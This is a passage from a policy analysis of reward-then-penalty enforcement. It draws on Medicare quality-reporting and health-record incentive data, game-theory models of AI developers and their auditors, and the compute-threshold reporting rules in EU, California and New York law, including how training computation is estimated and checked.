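CMS made the first penalty easy to avoid. A professional could avoid the 2015 cut by reporting just one valid measure or by asking CMS to work out the results from ordinary bills. As a result, 98% of the 457,628 professionals who faced that cut had sent in nothing. For the 2016 cut, CMS withdrew the second option and generally required three measures, covering at least half of the relevant patients. The number of individual participants who faced a cut despite sending in data rose from 359 to 83,596. To avoid the 2017 cut, professionals usually had to report nine measures, according to CMS's *2016 Physician Quality Reporting System (PQRS) Payment Adjustment* (2015).

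Lenient early penalties protect people who comply from false alarms while they learn the rules, but also make the figures harder to interpret. Although participation had grown, the number of professionals who faced a cut rose from 457,628 in 2015 to 558,885 in 2016 because the standard was higher. By 2018 it had fallen to 435,111.

Many of those who did not report had little to lose. Of the professionals who faced the 2016 cut, 47% had billed Medicare for $10,000 or less, so a 2% cut would cost them at most about $200 at the same level of billing. A quarter had billed $2,500 or less and stood to lose at most $50. Reporting would have cost most of them more than that in staff time. Professionals who worked alone made up 15% of those eligible but 28% of those who faced the cut. Among social workers, 88% faced the cut, compared with 16% of pathologists. A penalty set as a share of income from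 the regulated activity costs a party little if that activity is a sideline. However, 13% of those who faced the cut had billed over $100,000 and stood to lose at least $2,000, so small stakes don't explain every failure to report.

There is also no obvious sign that the cuts drove professionals out of Medicare. The number eligible to report rose every year, from about 690,000 in 2007 to 1.4 million in 2016. But that number depends partly on how many measures CMS offered, and some professionals could have left even as it rose.

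The successor scheme, the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, began in 2017 and combined rewards with penalties. AMDA's *CMS Releases 2017 Quality Payment Program Experience Report* gives a participation rate of 95%, compared with 72% under the old scheme. The rate rose partly because CMS exempted professionals who treated few Medicare patients or billed Medicare for small amounts, and they were the least likely to report under the old rules. CMS warns against drawing conclusions about the new scheme from the old one's data.

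### Payments for electronic health records

Medicare spent much more to get doctors to use electronic health records. To qualify under the HITECH Act of 2009, a professional had to own a certified system and make "meaningful use" of it, for example by sending more than 40% of prescriptions electronically. The law again used fixed dates, with payments starting in 2011 and fee cuts for those who still didn't qualify starting in 2015.

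Medicare offered more to professionals who started early. Those who first qualified in 2011 could collect up to $43,720 over five years. The maximum fell to $38,220 for those who started in 2013 and to $23,520 for those who started in 2014. Anyone who waited until 2015 received nothing. Medicare paid $6.1 billion to 250,470 professionals between May 2011 and June 2014, or about $24,000 each.

To claim the money, professionals entered their own figures on a website and declared that they met the requirements. CMS checked few of the documents behind these claims. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) drew a random sample of 100 of the professionals paid, and describes the results in HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017). Fourteen hadn't shown that they met the requirements:

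- Twelve could not produce the documents to support their claims. Half of these had no record of the required security check on their systems.
- One had used 90 days of data when the rules required a full year.
- One saw less than 20% of patients at a location with a certified system, when the rules required at least 50%.

From this sample, the inspector general estimated that CMS had wrongly paid $729 million, about 12% of the total. Because the sample had only 100 professionals, the true share of unqualified recipients could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The estimate also counts doctors who clearly didn't qualify, such as the one with a certified system for under 20% of patients, together with doctors who may have carried out a security check but lost the paperwork.

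This 14% is a share of recipients, whereas the missed-violation rate is a share of violators. To calculate that rate, the inspector general would also have had to count the unqualified professionals whose claims CMS turned down. CMS probably turned down few of them, since it relied mostly on what professionals reported about themselves.

As a remedy, CMS preferred to audit the claims it considered riskiest. The inspector general replied that these audits were not catching errors like the ones in the sample, and recommended that CMS also check documents at random. An authority with a switch point would need random checks anyway, because targeted audits give a biased estimate of the compliance rate.

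CMS itself caused some of the errors, making 471 overpayments totalling $2.3 million because it treated professionals who had transferred from another health record programme as new participants. Errors in hospital payments were more frequent but less costly. In a later audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General found errors in 50 of 99 sampled payments, but they amounted to less than 1% of the $10.8 billion total.

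The payment records can't show how many doctors bought a system because of the money, since those who already had one could also claim. Some hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, were not eligible for the payments, so comparing them with eligible hospitals can help measure the effect of the whole package. This comparison can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties, because eligible hospitals knew from the beginning that both were coming.

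Payments under one of the two Medicare programmes may also have made it easier to comply with the other, just as the other's penalties began. A practice with an electronic records system could use it to send in its quality data. The number of professionals who reported this way more than doubled in 2014, to over 50,000.

### Rewards alone, and the question of order

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme, which ran from 2000 to 2009, had no penalty phase. It offered public recognition and a lower priority for routine inspections to factories and other sites with good environmental records. The lighter inspections resemble those in Harrington's model, except that sites had to apply for them. Because only sites with good records could join, a difference between members and other sites wouldn't show that the rewards had improved behaviour. Members also still faced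 ordinary environmental penalties, so even this programme didn't test rewards in isolation.

The Medicare programmes are better evidence about administration than about incentives. Despite a rushed start and faulty software, the agency moved about a million professionals from bonuses to fee cuts, and its records give figures for costs and mistakes. The records can't show that paying first helped, because no group of professionals faced penalties first, or both bonuses and penalties from the start. Congress could have tested this by randomly assigning regions to start with bonuses or fee cuts, though doctors in the fee-cut regions would no doubt have objected. In AI compute reporting, randomly dividing only twenty developers would leave too few in each group to detect anything but a very large difference.

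## Game models of AI developers and their auditors

Because there are so few AI developers to experiment on, most theory about how they respond to incentives comes from game models. Most of these models use the same imitation rule as Nguyen and colleagues, under which developers tend to copy rivals that earn more.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, describe two developers racing to dominate a market through AI. A safe developer pays c in each round for precautions and moves at speed 1, which takes it to the finish in an average of W rounds. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. In each round the two share a market income of b in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize, B. If an unsafe developer wins,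 there is a probability q of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. The average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Unsafe developer** | (1 − q)[sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − q)[sB/2W + b/2] |

The prize is worth more per round when the winner is unsafe, because the race ends sooner. In the paper's main example, B is 10,000, W is 100, b is 4 and c is 1. Suppose unsafe development is one and a half times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster. Two safe developers earn 51 each per round. If only one is unsafe, it earns about 61 and the other earns 0.6. If both are unsafe, they earn about 31 each. Each developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both choose to be unsafe and earn less than if both had been safe.

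This dilemma arises only for some values of the risk, q, and the speed advantage, s. When the prize is large, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if q is above 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety only if safe developers earn more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires q to be above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any incentives. Between 33% and 78%, they choose unsafe development, although they would all earn more if they were all safe. Below 33%, they earn more as a group from unsafe development, and Han and colleagues treat it as the better outcome.

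A developer can't solve the problem by starting safely and then copying its rival's previous move, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round, keeps it and takes the whole prize. This supports the warning from Askell and colleagues that very rapid progress could make cooperation among AI developers resemble a one-shot game.

The lower limit calls for caution because a disaster in this model harms only the developer that caused it. With s = 1.5, a 30% risk of disaster is acceptable in the model. If the disaster also harmed the public, the acceptable risk would be lower, perhaps much lower.

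### Slowing rivals down or speeding them up

In this model, developers reward and punish each other by changing each other's speed rather than income. A developer might punish an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and might reward a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows down the developer that takes it.

Suppose first that a punisher loses as much speed as it takes from its rival. If punishment cuts the unsafe developer's speed from s to s″, the payoffs for a long race with a large prize imply that punishers do better than unsafe developers when:

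q > 1 − 1/(s + 2s″)

With s = 1.5, halving the unsafe developer's speed lowers the limit from 78% to 67%. Stopping it completely lowers the limit to 33%, which removes the dilemma. The punisher also stops itself in that case, but punishers still race one another at full speed. Punishment can therefore work even when it is very inefficient, whereas in ordinary cooperation games it has to harm the punisher much less than the target.

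Highly efficient punishment creates a different problem, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A punisher that can slow its rival a great deal while losing little itself overtakes the rival and wins the prize. Punishers then displace unsafe developers even where the risk is low enough for faster development to be the better outcome.

A developer that rewards safe rivals does better than an unsafe one when:

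q > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s)

Rewards therefore help only if they add more to the recipient's speed than they take from the giver's. In one of the paper's examples, a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, which lowers the limit from 78% to 44%. This reward is very large, since the normal safe speed is 1. Over most of the range that Han and colleagues tested, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did.

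Rewards also suffer from free-riding. A safe developer does better by accepting help without giving any, so rewarders stay rare. They still help safety spread, because they displace unsafe developers before they are themselves displaced by safe free-riders. When both rewards and punishments are available, punishers replace rewarders, as in Hilbe and Sigmund's model. An authority that paid for the rewards would avoid the free-riding, but Han and colleagues leave such institutional incentives, and combinations of rewards and punishments, to later work.

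Rewards don't cause over-regulation, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice while the risk of a technology is unclear. They suggest that penalties may work better once the risk is known to be high. This is a separate argument for starting with rewards, and it implies a different time to switch. An authority following it would move to penalties when it had evidence of serious risk, even if compliance was still at 10%.

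The argument applies better to safety testing than to compute reporting, because a developer could win a race by skipping months of tests, while leaving out a report saves some staff time and hardly speeds up training.

### Why paying auditors for violations fails

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private auditors to the race model, in which developers watch each other. It models a "regulatory market", a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private firms to check that the targets are met. Bova and colleagues call these firms regulators, but in the model they work as auditors.

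An auditor chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. In the main example, an auditor that invests pays 1 and detects 60% of unsafe companies, while one that doesn't invest detects none. Companies it catches must slow to half the safe speed. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to be safe. When the risk and speed advantage create a dilemma, many companies are safe only if their auditor is good.

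Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. Under a bounty, an auditor receives a payment, g, when it catches an unsafe company. Under what they call vigilant incentives, it receives g unless it fails to catch an unsafe company that it should have caught. With g = 1.2, an auditor's average payoffs are:

| What companies do | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilance: good auditor | Vigilance: poor auditor |
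|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Bounties fail, as the middle row shows, because a good auditor deters the companies it checks, so it has nobody to catch and can't recover the cost of its tools. Auditors learn not to invest in tools, and the companies become unsafe again. Under vigilant incentives, a good auditor keeps its payment because nothing unsafe gets past it, while a poor auditor loses its payment when it misses something unsafe.

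The numerical example makes bounties look slightly worse than they are, because its bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the cost of good tools even when every company is unsafe. That would take a bounty above 1.67. But even with a bounty of 2, a good auditor earns 0.2 only while companies are unsafe, and loses 1 once they respond by becoming safe. No bounty is large enough to prevent this loss, because the auditor has no unsafe companies left to catch and so collects no bounties.

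The inspection game has the same difficulty. Bova and colleagues solve it by paying for deterrence. If companies respond to the quality of their auditor, investing is worthwhile when:

g > (extra cost of good tools)/(1 − m̂²)

Here m̂ is the share of unsafe companies that a poor auditor catches. It is squared because each auditor is responsible for two competing companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both. If a poor auditor catches nobody, the payment g must exceed only the extra cost, which is 1. In the simulations, expected welfare jumps once g passes this level. If a poor auditor catches half of unsafe companies, g must exceed 1.33.

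Vigilant incentives don't make every auditor invest in tools. If companies gradually become safe regardless of who audits them, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so auditors stop investing until unsafe companies return. If companies are unsafe regardless of who audits them, investing isn't profitable either. A much larger payment would keep more auditors investing, but it would also make them slow companies down in cases where speed is better in the model.

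### Who checks the auditors?

The scheme works only if the government finds out when an auditor has missed something, and the payoffs assume that it always does. If the government could do that immediately and cheaply, it would hardly need the auditors, so the assumption makes most sense if it discovers misses later, for example after an accident. If it discovered only a quarter of them, a poor auditor would keep its payment three times out of four, and by the same reasoning g would have to be above 4 instead of 1. The share could be even lower for hidden training runs, which may never cause an accident.

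The model does not include false alarms, although Bova and colleagues warn that a bounty could tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate violations. Vigilant incentives might create a similar temptation, because an auditor loses its payment only for missing a violation and could protect itself by failing every company it checked. To prevent this, the government would need to reopen some failed audits as well as some passed ones, and withhold payment for false alarms as well as missed violations.

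Auditors' fees from AI companies could also work against the scheme, because Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors that they think will judge them favourably. In the model, this extra income is part of the fixed difference in profit between good and poor auditors. In a real market, the difference could grow as the stakes for AI companies rose, and the government's payment would then have to grow too.

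Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government that audits companies directly and always detects 60% of unsafe ones. The government eliminates the dilemma, but it also slows companies down where speed is better in the model. Private auditors do this less because they stop investing when they can't deter anyone. The regulatory market therefore achieves higher welfare when averaged over a wide range of risks and speeds.

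This comparison depends heavily on what welfare includes. Bova and colleagues give an illustrative case in which language models carry a 50% risk of a misinformation disaster and cutting corners makes development four times as fast (s = 4). Speed is mostly the better outcome in this case, because safety becomes better only when the risk exceeds 75%. But this counts only the harm to the company responsible, which they acknowledge is inaccurate. When they add harm to outsiders equal to a fifth of the social benefit of faster AI, stronger regulation looks much better, and with enough outside harm over-regulation stops being an important concern. The direct government auditor does worse in the comparison mainly because of over-regulation, so its disadvantage would presumably shrink too.

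### Journalists and users as inspectors

Journalists and other commentators may monitor developers alongside an authority. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators who recommend whether users should adopt an AI system. A commentator can investigate, which lowers its payoff but always produces a correct recommendation. Without an investigation, the recommendation is wrong with probability w. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation, and a wrong one damages it.

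If all users follow recommendations, investigating pays when:

w × (reputation gained when right + reputation lost when wrong) > cost of investigating

With w = 50%, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if the two effects on reputation add up to more than 1. If it costs 5, they must add up to more than 10. Whether scrutiny works therefore depends largely on the cost of investigating.

Commentators who investigate developers can replace regulation. In the main example, a developer earns 4 if users adopt its system and pays 0.5 to make it safe. If a commentator exposes the developer as unsafe, it sells nothing, so being safe leaves it 3.5 better off even without a fine. Regulators then have no reason to spend money on enforcement, and they stop.

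Without investigation, a wrong recommendation makes a safe developer lose its sales and lets an unsafe one keep them. If regulators are inactive as well, a developer does better by being safe only when 4(1 − 2w) > 0.5, where w is the rate of both false alarms and missed violations. This is the compliance condition for audits with errors, and it holds when w is below about 44%.

Commentators can instead investigate the regulator. Users then adopt AI only if the regulator is enforcing the rules effectively. The regulator gains 4 from adoption, for example through taxes on sales, so it will pay 0.5 for effective enforcement but not 5. This scrutiny supports regulation but doesn't replace it, and developers still need to face a penalty larger than the cost of safety.

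For compute reporting, scrutiny of the regulator looks more promising than scrutiny of developers. Users lose little by choosing a model whose developer failed to file a report, so a developer exposed for this might not lose many sales. Journalists can also find out how many audits an authority carried out more easily than they can find a hidden training run.

In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users can also check a developer's system themselves. They deal with the same developer repeatedly, and each check reduces their payoff. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and others stop using it after discovering that it is unsafe. One group checks every time until it has seen a set number of safe rounds in a row, then checks only occasionally. Bashir and colleagues define trust as this reduction in checking.

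Under their payoffs, a penalty that is too small by itself can still make safety more profitable if users check developers and leave unsafe ones. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs 1 and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.5. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 per round and a safe one earns 3. If users check and leave, an unsafe developer sells only in the first round, so over ten rounds it averages 0.35 per round, far less than the safe developer's 3.

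As in the inspection game, however, users have no reason to check once every developer complies, and when they stop checking, unsafe development becomes profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that most people adopt, and safe AI that most people adopt. The third requires a penalty above the cost of safety and a cost of checking low enough that users check at least occasionally.

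### Combining a reward and a penalty

Only one of these models lets a central authority both reward and penalize AI companies. In *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study companies that choose between producing true and false information. A company that produces true information receives a reward of F if the government is regulating, and one that produces false information pays a penalty of αF. True information costs C more to produce but brings in sales of R if users adopt it. If users adopt false information, the company that produced it loses L in reputation.

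The outcome in which every company is truthful, all users adopt the information and the government regulates is stable only if:

F(1 + α) + R + L > C

Users must also gain from adopting the information, and the government must gain from regulating. In one of the paper's simulations, C is 20, R is 3, L is 8 and F is 2. Sales and reputation then cover 11 of the 20, so the reward and penalty together must exceed 9. With a reward of 2, the penalty must exceed 7.

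Only the sum of the reward and the penalty matters to a company, as in the simple compliance condition. A reward of 7 and a penalty just above 2 would work equally well. The two combinations would cost the government different amounts, but the model omits this difference because the government's payoff includes neither the rewards it pays nor the penalties it collects. The model therefore offers no reason to switch from one tool to the other.

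The model's assumptions also rule out the main problem of the inspection game, which is that high compliance weakens the inspector's reason to inspect. A government that doesn't regulate suffers a fixed loss even if every company is truthful, and its gain from regulating rises when more companies are truthful and more users adopt their information. High compliance therefore gives the government more reason to regulate.

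Under Li and colleagues' stability conditions, companies can remain truthful without regulation if R + L > C, and without market pressure if F(1 + α) > C. Regulation and market pressure are both needed only when neither is strong enough alone. The paper's conclusion that neither can curb misinformation alone is therefore stronger than its conditions support.

### Audits that find large violations more easily

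In most of these models, an audit detects a violation either always or with a fixed probability. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the chance of detection depends on the size of the violation. The paper covers laws that let people have their personal data deleted. A company that has trained an AI model on the data must also remove the data's influence from the model, which is called machine unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly.

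Let ε measure how much influence may remain, with 0 for complete deletion. If an auditor runs n independent tests and fails the company when any one of them detects a problem, the chance of detection in the main analysis is:

1 − e^(−nε)

The auditor keeps the fine and pays for each test. If the fine is 20 and a test costs 1, its most profitable number of tests is ln(20ε)/ε, or none if ε is below 0.05:

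| Remaining influence (ε) | Tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 95% |

The auditor ignores very small violations, tests most when violations are moderate, and needs fewer tests for large ones. When more people ask for deletion, full compliance damages the model more, so the company deletes less thoroughly. Unexpectedly, if fines and the number of requests are both high, the auditor can test less because the company's violations become so easy to detect. Lin and colleagues note that China, with steep fines and probably many requests, told companies in 2025 to audit their handling of personal data less often. Their only evidence is a comparison of China with the European Union, which can't show that this was the reason.

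Something similar may hold for training runs, since very large ones need more chips and electricity and should be harder to hide. An authority could then rarely miss violations among the runs it cares about most, even if it missed many runs just above the compute threshold.

Lin and colleagues set the false-alarm rate to zero in their main analysis. They say that testers commonly use a rate of 5% or lower, and report that their main results hold when they relax the assumption. But even a low rate is serious when a single failed test is enough to fail a company. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a company that had deleted everything would have a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests. At 1%, the chance would still be about 10%. An authority that ran many checks on each compute report would face the same problem unless it investigated a failed check before imposing a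 fine.

Lin and colleagues also ask whether the auditor should announce how many tests it will run. Announcing the number always raises the auditor's payoff, which combines fines, testing costs and the quality of deletion, because it commits the auditor in advance, as in the inspection game. Commitment improves compliance only if the auditor places enough weight on compliance. An auditor that cares mainly about money commits to fewer tests, so the company deletes less thoroughly, and the auditor saves on tests and collects more in fines.

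### Rules that apply only downstream

An authority also has to decide which companies a duty covers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. In this model, a weak minimum safety standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the specialist.

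A minimum safety standard for the specialist's product can reduce total safety, because the first company can leave the work to the specialist. Suppose that without a rule the first company would contribute 3 units of safety and the specialist 2, for a total of 5. If a rule requires the product to reach 4, the first company knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall. It might then contribute only 1 unit, leaving the specialist to add 3, and the total would fall to 4. A stronger standard that applies to both companies can instead benefit both, because each can rely on the other to invest.

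The closest equivalent in compute reporting would be a rule that covered only companies that adapt existing models. The original developer would then have less reason to keep good records of its training, and the adapter might be unable to reconstruct them.

### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, developer and regulator. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. Each player received a description of the situation and the payoffs, and chose between two actions. In some games, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation.

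The two language models often behaved in opposite ways. In single-round games with GPT-4o, linking trust to reputation made the users it played more trusting and the developers and regulators more compliant. With Mistral Large, the same change led users not to trust AI, and developers and regulators not to do their jobs. Over ten rounds, cooperation among GPT-4o's developers and regulators started high and declined, while cooperation among Mistral Large's fell at first and then recovered.

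Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the language models combined the payoffs with attitudes from their training data, such as distrust of institutions. They warn that the choice of language model strongly affects the results.

The wording of the prompt may matter as well. Balabanova and colleagues ran the same two language models on their media game and published the full prompt. It labels each player's actions "Option A" and "Option B" without stating which label belongs to which action. For the developer, it describes rapid development first and caution second, but in the payoffs Option A is the cautious choice. The order is also reversed for the regulator and the user. If a language model matched the labels to the descriptions in order, its choice would therefore be recorded as the opposite action.

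These games show how two language models, both long superseded, responded to particular prompts. They could help predict what happens if companies or authorities let similar systems make regulatory decisions, one of the questions Buscemi and colleagues set out to answer. They don't show how the managers of an AI company would respond to a fine. Even the student experiments are better evidence of that, because the students kept the money they earned.

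### No model combines all three parts

A model of reward-then-penalty enforcement for AI developers would need a switch that depends on the compliance rate, audits that make both kinds of mistake, and developers deciding whether to comply. The models of AI regulation compare as follows:

| Model | Incentives | Audit errors | Do incentives depend on the compliance rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Developers slow unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones | None in the main model; a variant detects unsafe developers only some of the time | No |
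| Bova and colleagues | Payments to auditors; slower development for companies they catch | Missed violations only | No, although total bounties fall as violations do |
| Balabanova and colleagues | Lost sales and a fixed penalty | Both kinds, but only in recommendations without an investigation | No |
| Bashir and colleagues | Lost sales and a fixed penalty | None | No |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed reward and fixed penalty | None | Only indirectly, through the government's decision to regulate |
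| Lin and colleagues | Fine and compulsory deletion | Missed violations; no false alarms in the main analysis | No, there is only one company |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Fixed penalty, and trust that can depend on the regulator | None | No |

None of these models combines all three parts. Li and colleagues come closest on incentives and Lin and colleagues on audit errors, but combining their models would also require changing both. The government in Li and colleagues' model would have to pay for its rewards. The auditor in Lin and colleagues' model would have to audit many companies and use its own faulty tests to estimate how many comply. An auditor that also kept the fines would have a financial reason to report that compliance had passed the switch point before it had.

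## Compute reporting rules and how reports can be checked

Three main laws use compute thresholds, but only the European Union's AI Act requires developers to tell an authority when a model passes the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act use thresholds to decide which developers must submit other kinds of reports.

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
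|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Duty to notify when a model passes it | Yes, within two weeks | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Depends on the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Authority that receives reports | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
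| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### What each law asks for

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations in total. Its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, according to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so they should often know before training ends that the model will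 pass the threshold.

A developer can argue in its notification that the classification shouldn't apply to its model. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

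California's compute threshold determines which developers have duties, but no report has to contain a compute figure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that releases a model above 10^26 operations to publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A published report therefore shows that the developer thinks its model passed 10^26 operations, but not by how much. If a developer publishes nothing, the state can't tell from that whether the model was too small or the developer broke the law.

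New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company that meets that test. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their business or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. These statements will give New York a list of developers, but not of their training runs. The new office has broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, so it might ask for more detail later.

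Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine under any of these laws by early December 2026, and New York's isn't yet in force. There are therefore no audit records like Medicare's from which to estimate error rates.

The United States once had a federal reporting requirement closer to the European one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

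The current federal commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must have hired their auditors. In Congress, three major proposals would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has become law.

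### How to count training computation

There are two common ways to estimate training computation. One starts from the model's design. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more:

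Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

Operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

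Suppose that a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 9.9 × 10^25 operations. The developer uses 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At 40% utilisation, the second formula gives 9.8 × 10^25, almost the same figure. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates would have to guess the rest:

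| Assumption | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit numbers, 30% utilisation | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 12.3 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit numbers (half the peak speed), 40% utilisation | 4.9 × 10^25 |

The developer can measure its own utilisation, so its estimate should be much more accurate. The Commission's guidelines accept any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. For this run, that allows estimates from about 7 × 10^25 to 13 × 10^25. The margin doesn't matter under the EU threshold, because the whole range is far above 10^25, but it determines whether California's law applies.

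Laws can also differ on which computation counts. The AI Act's preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. If the developer had used a model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens, that would have added 10^25 operations, at two per parameter per token, and brought the total to 10.9 × 10^25. California's law counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" as well as the original run, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer and an auditor with the same facts about this run could therefore reach different conclusions about whether it passed 10^26.

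Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, raises the same question. The Commission's guidelines add the larger model's computation to the smaller model's total, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). California's definition doesn't mention distillation either.

### How wrong outside estimates can be

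In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. This gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates.

Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst, revised an estimate of the training compute for Anthropic's Opus 4 models within a day, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The earlier guess was about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations by the first formula. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. Nesov also lowered the assumed utilisation from between 60% and 70% to perhaps 40%, and now thinks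 that Anthropic trained with 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers. The estimate fell by a factor of four, from three times California's threshold to below it. The new figures are still guesses, chosen to fit Anthropic's statement.

Anthropic had already made a similar correction about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a note that Willison (2025) published, the company said that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

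An authority that relied on outside estimates to find unreported runs would have wrongly flagged some of these models. Such estimates can help it decide whom to audit, but they are too unreliable to justify a fine.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor with access to a developer's records can compare several of them. For the run in the example, they would show roughly the following:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
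|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Parameters, tokens and utilisation, and so about 9.9 × 10^25 operations | Whether the logs include every run |
| Cloud bills | About 35 million chip-hours | What the chips were doing |
| Chip inventory | 16,000 H100s, which can perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days | How hard the chips worked, and whether the developer rented others |
| Power use | About 22 megawatts for 90 days, including servers and cooling | Whether the chips were training a model or serving customers |

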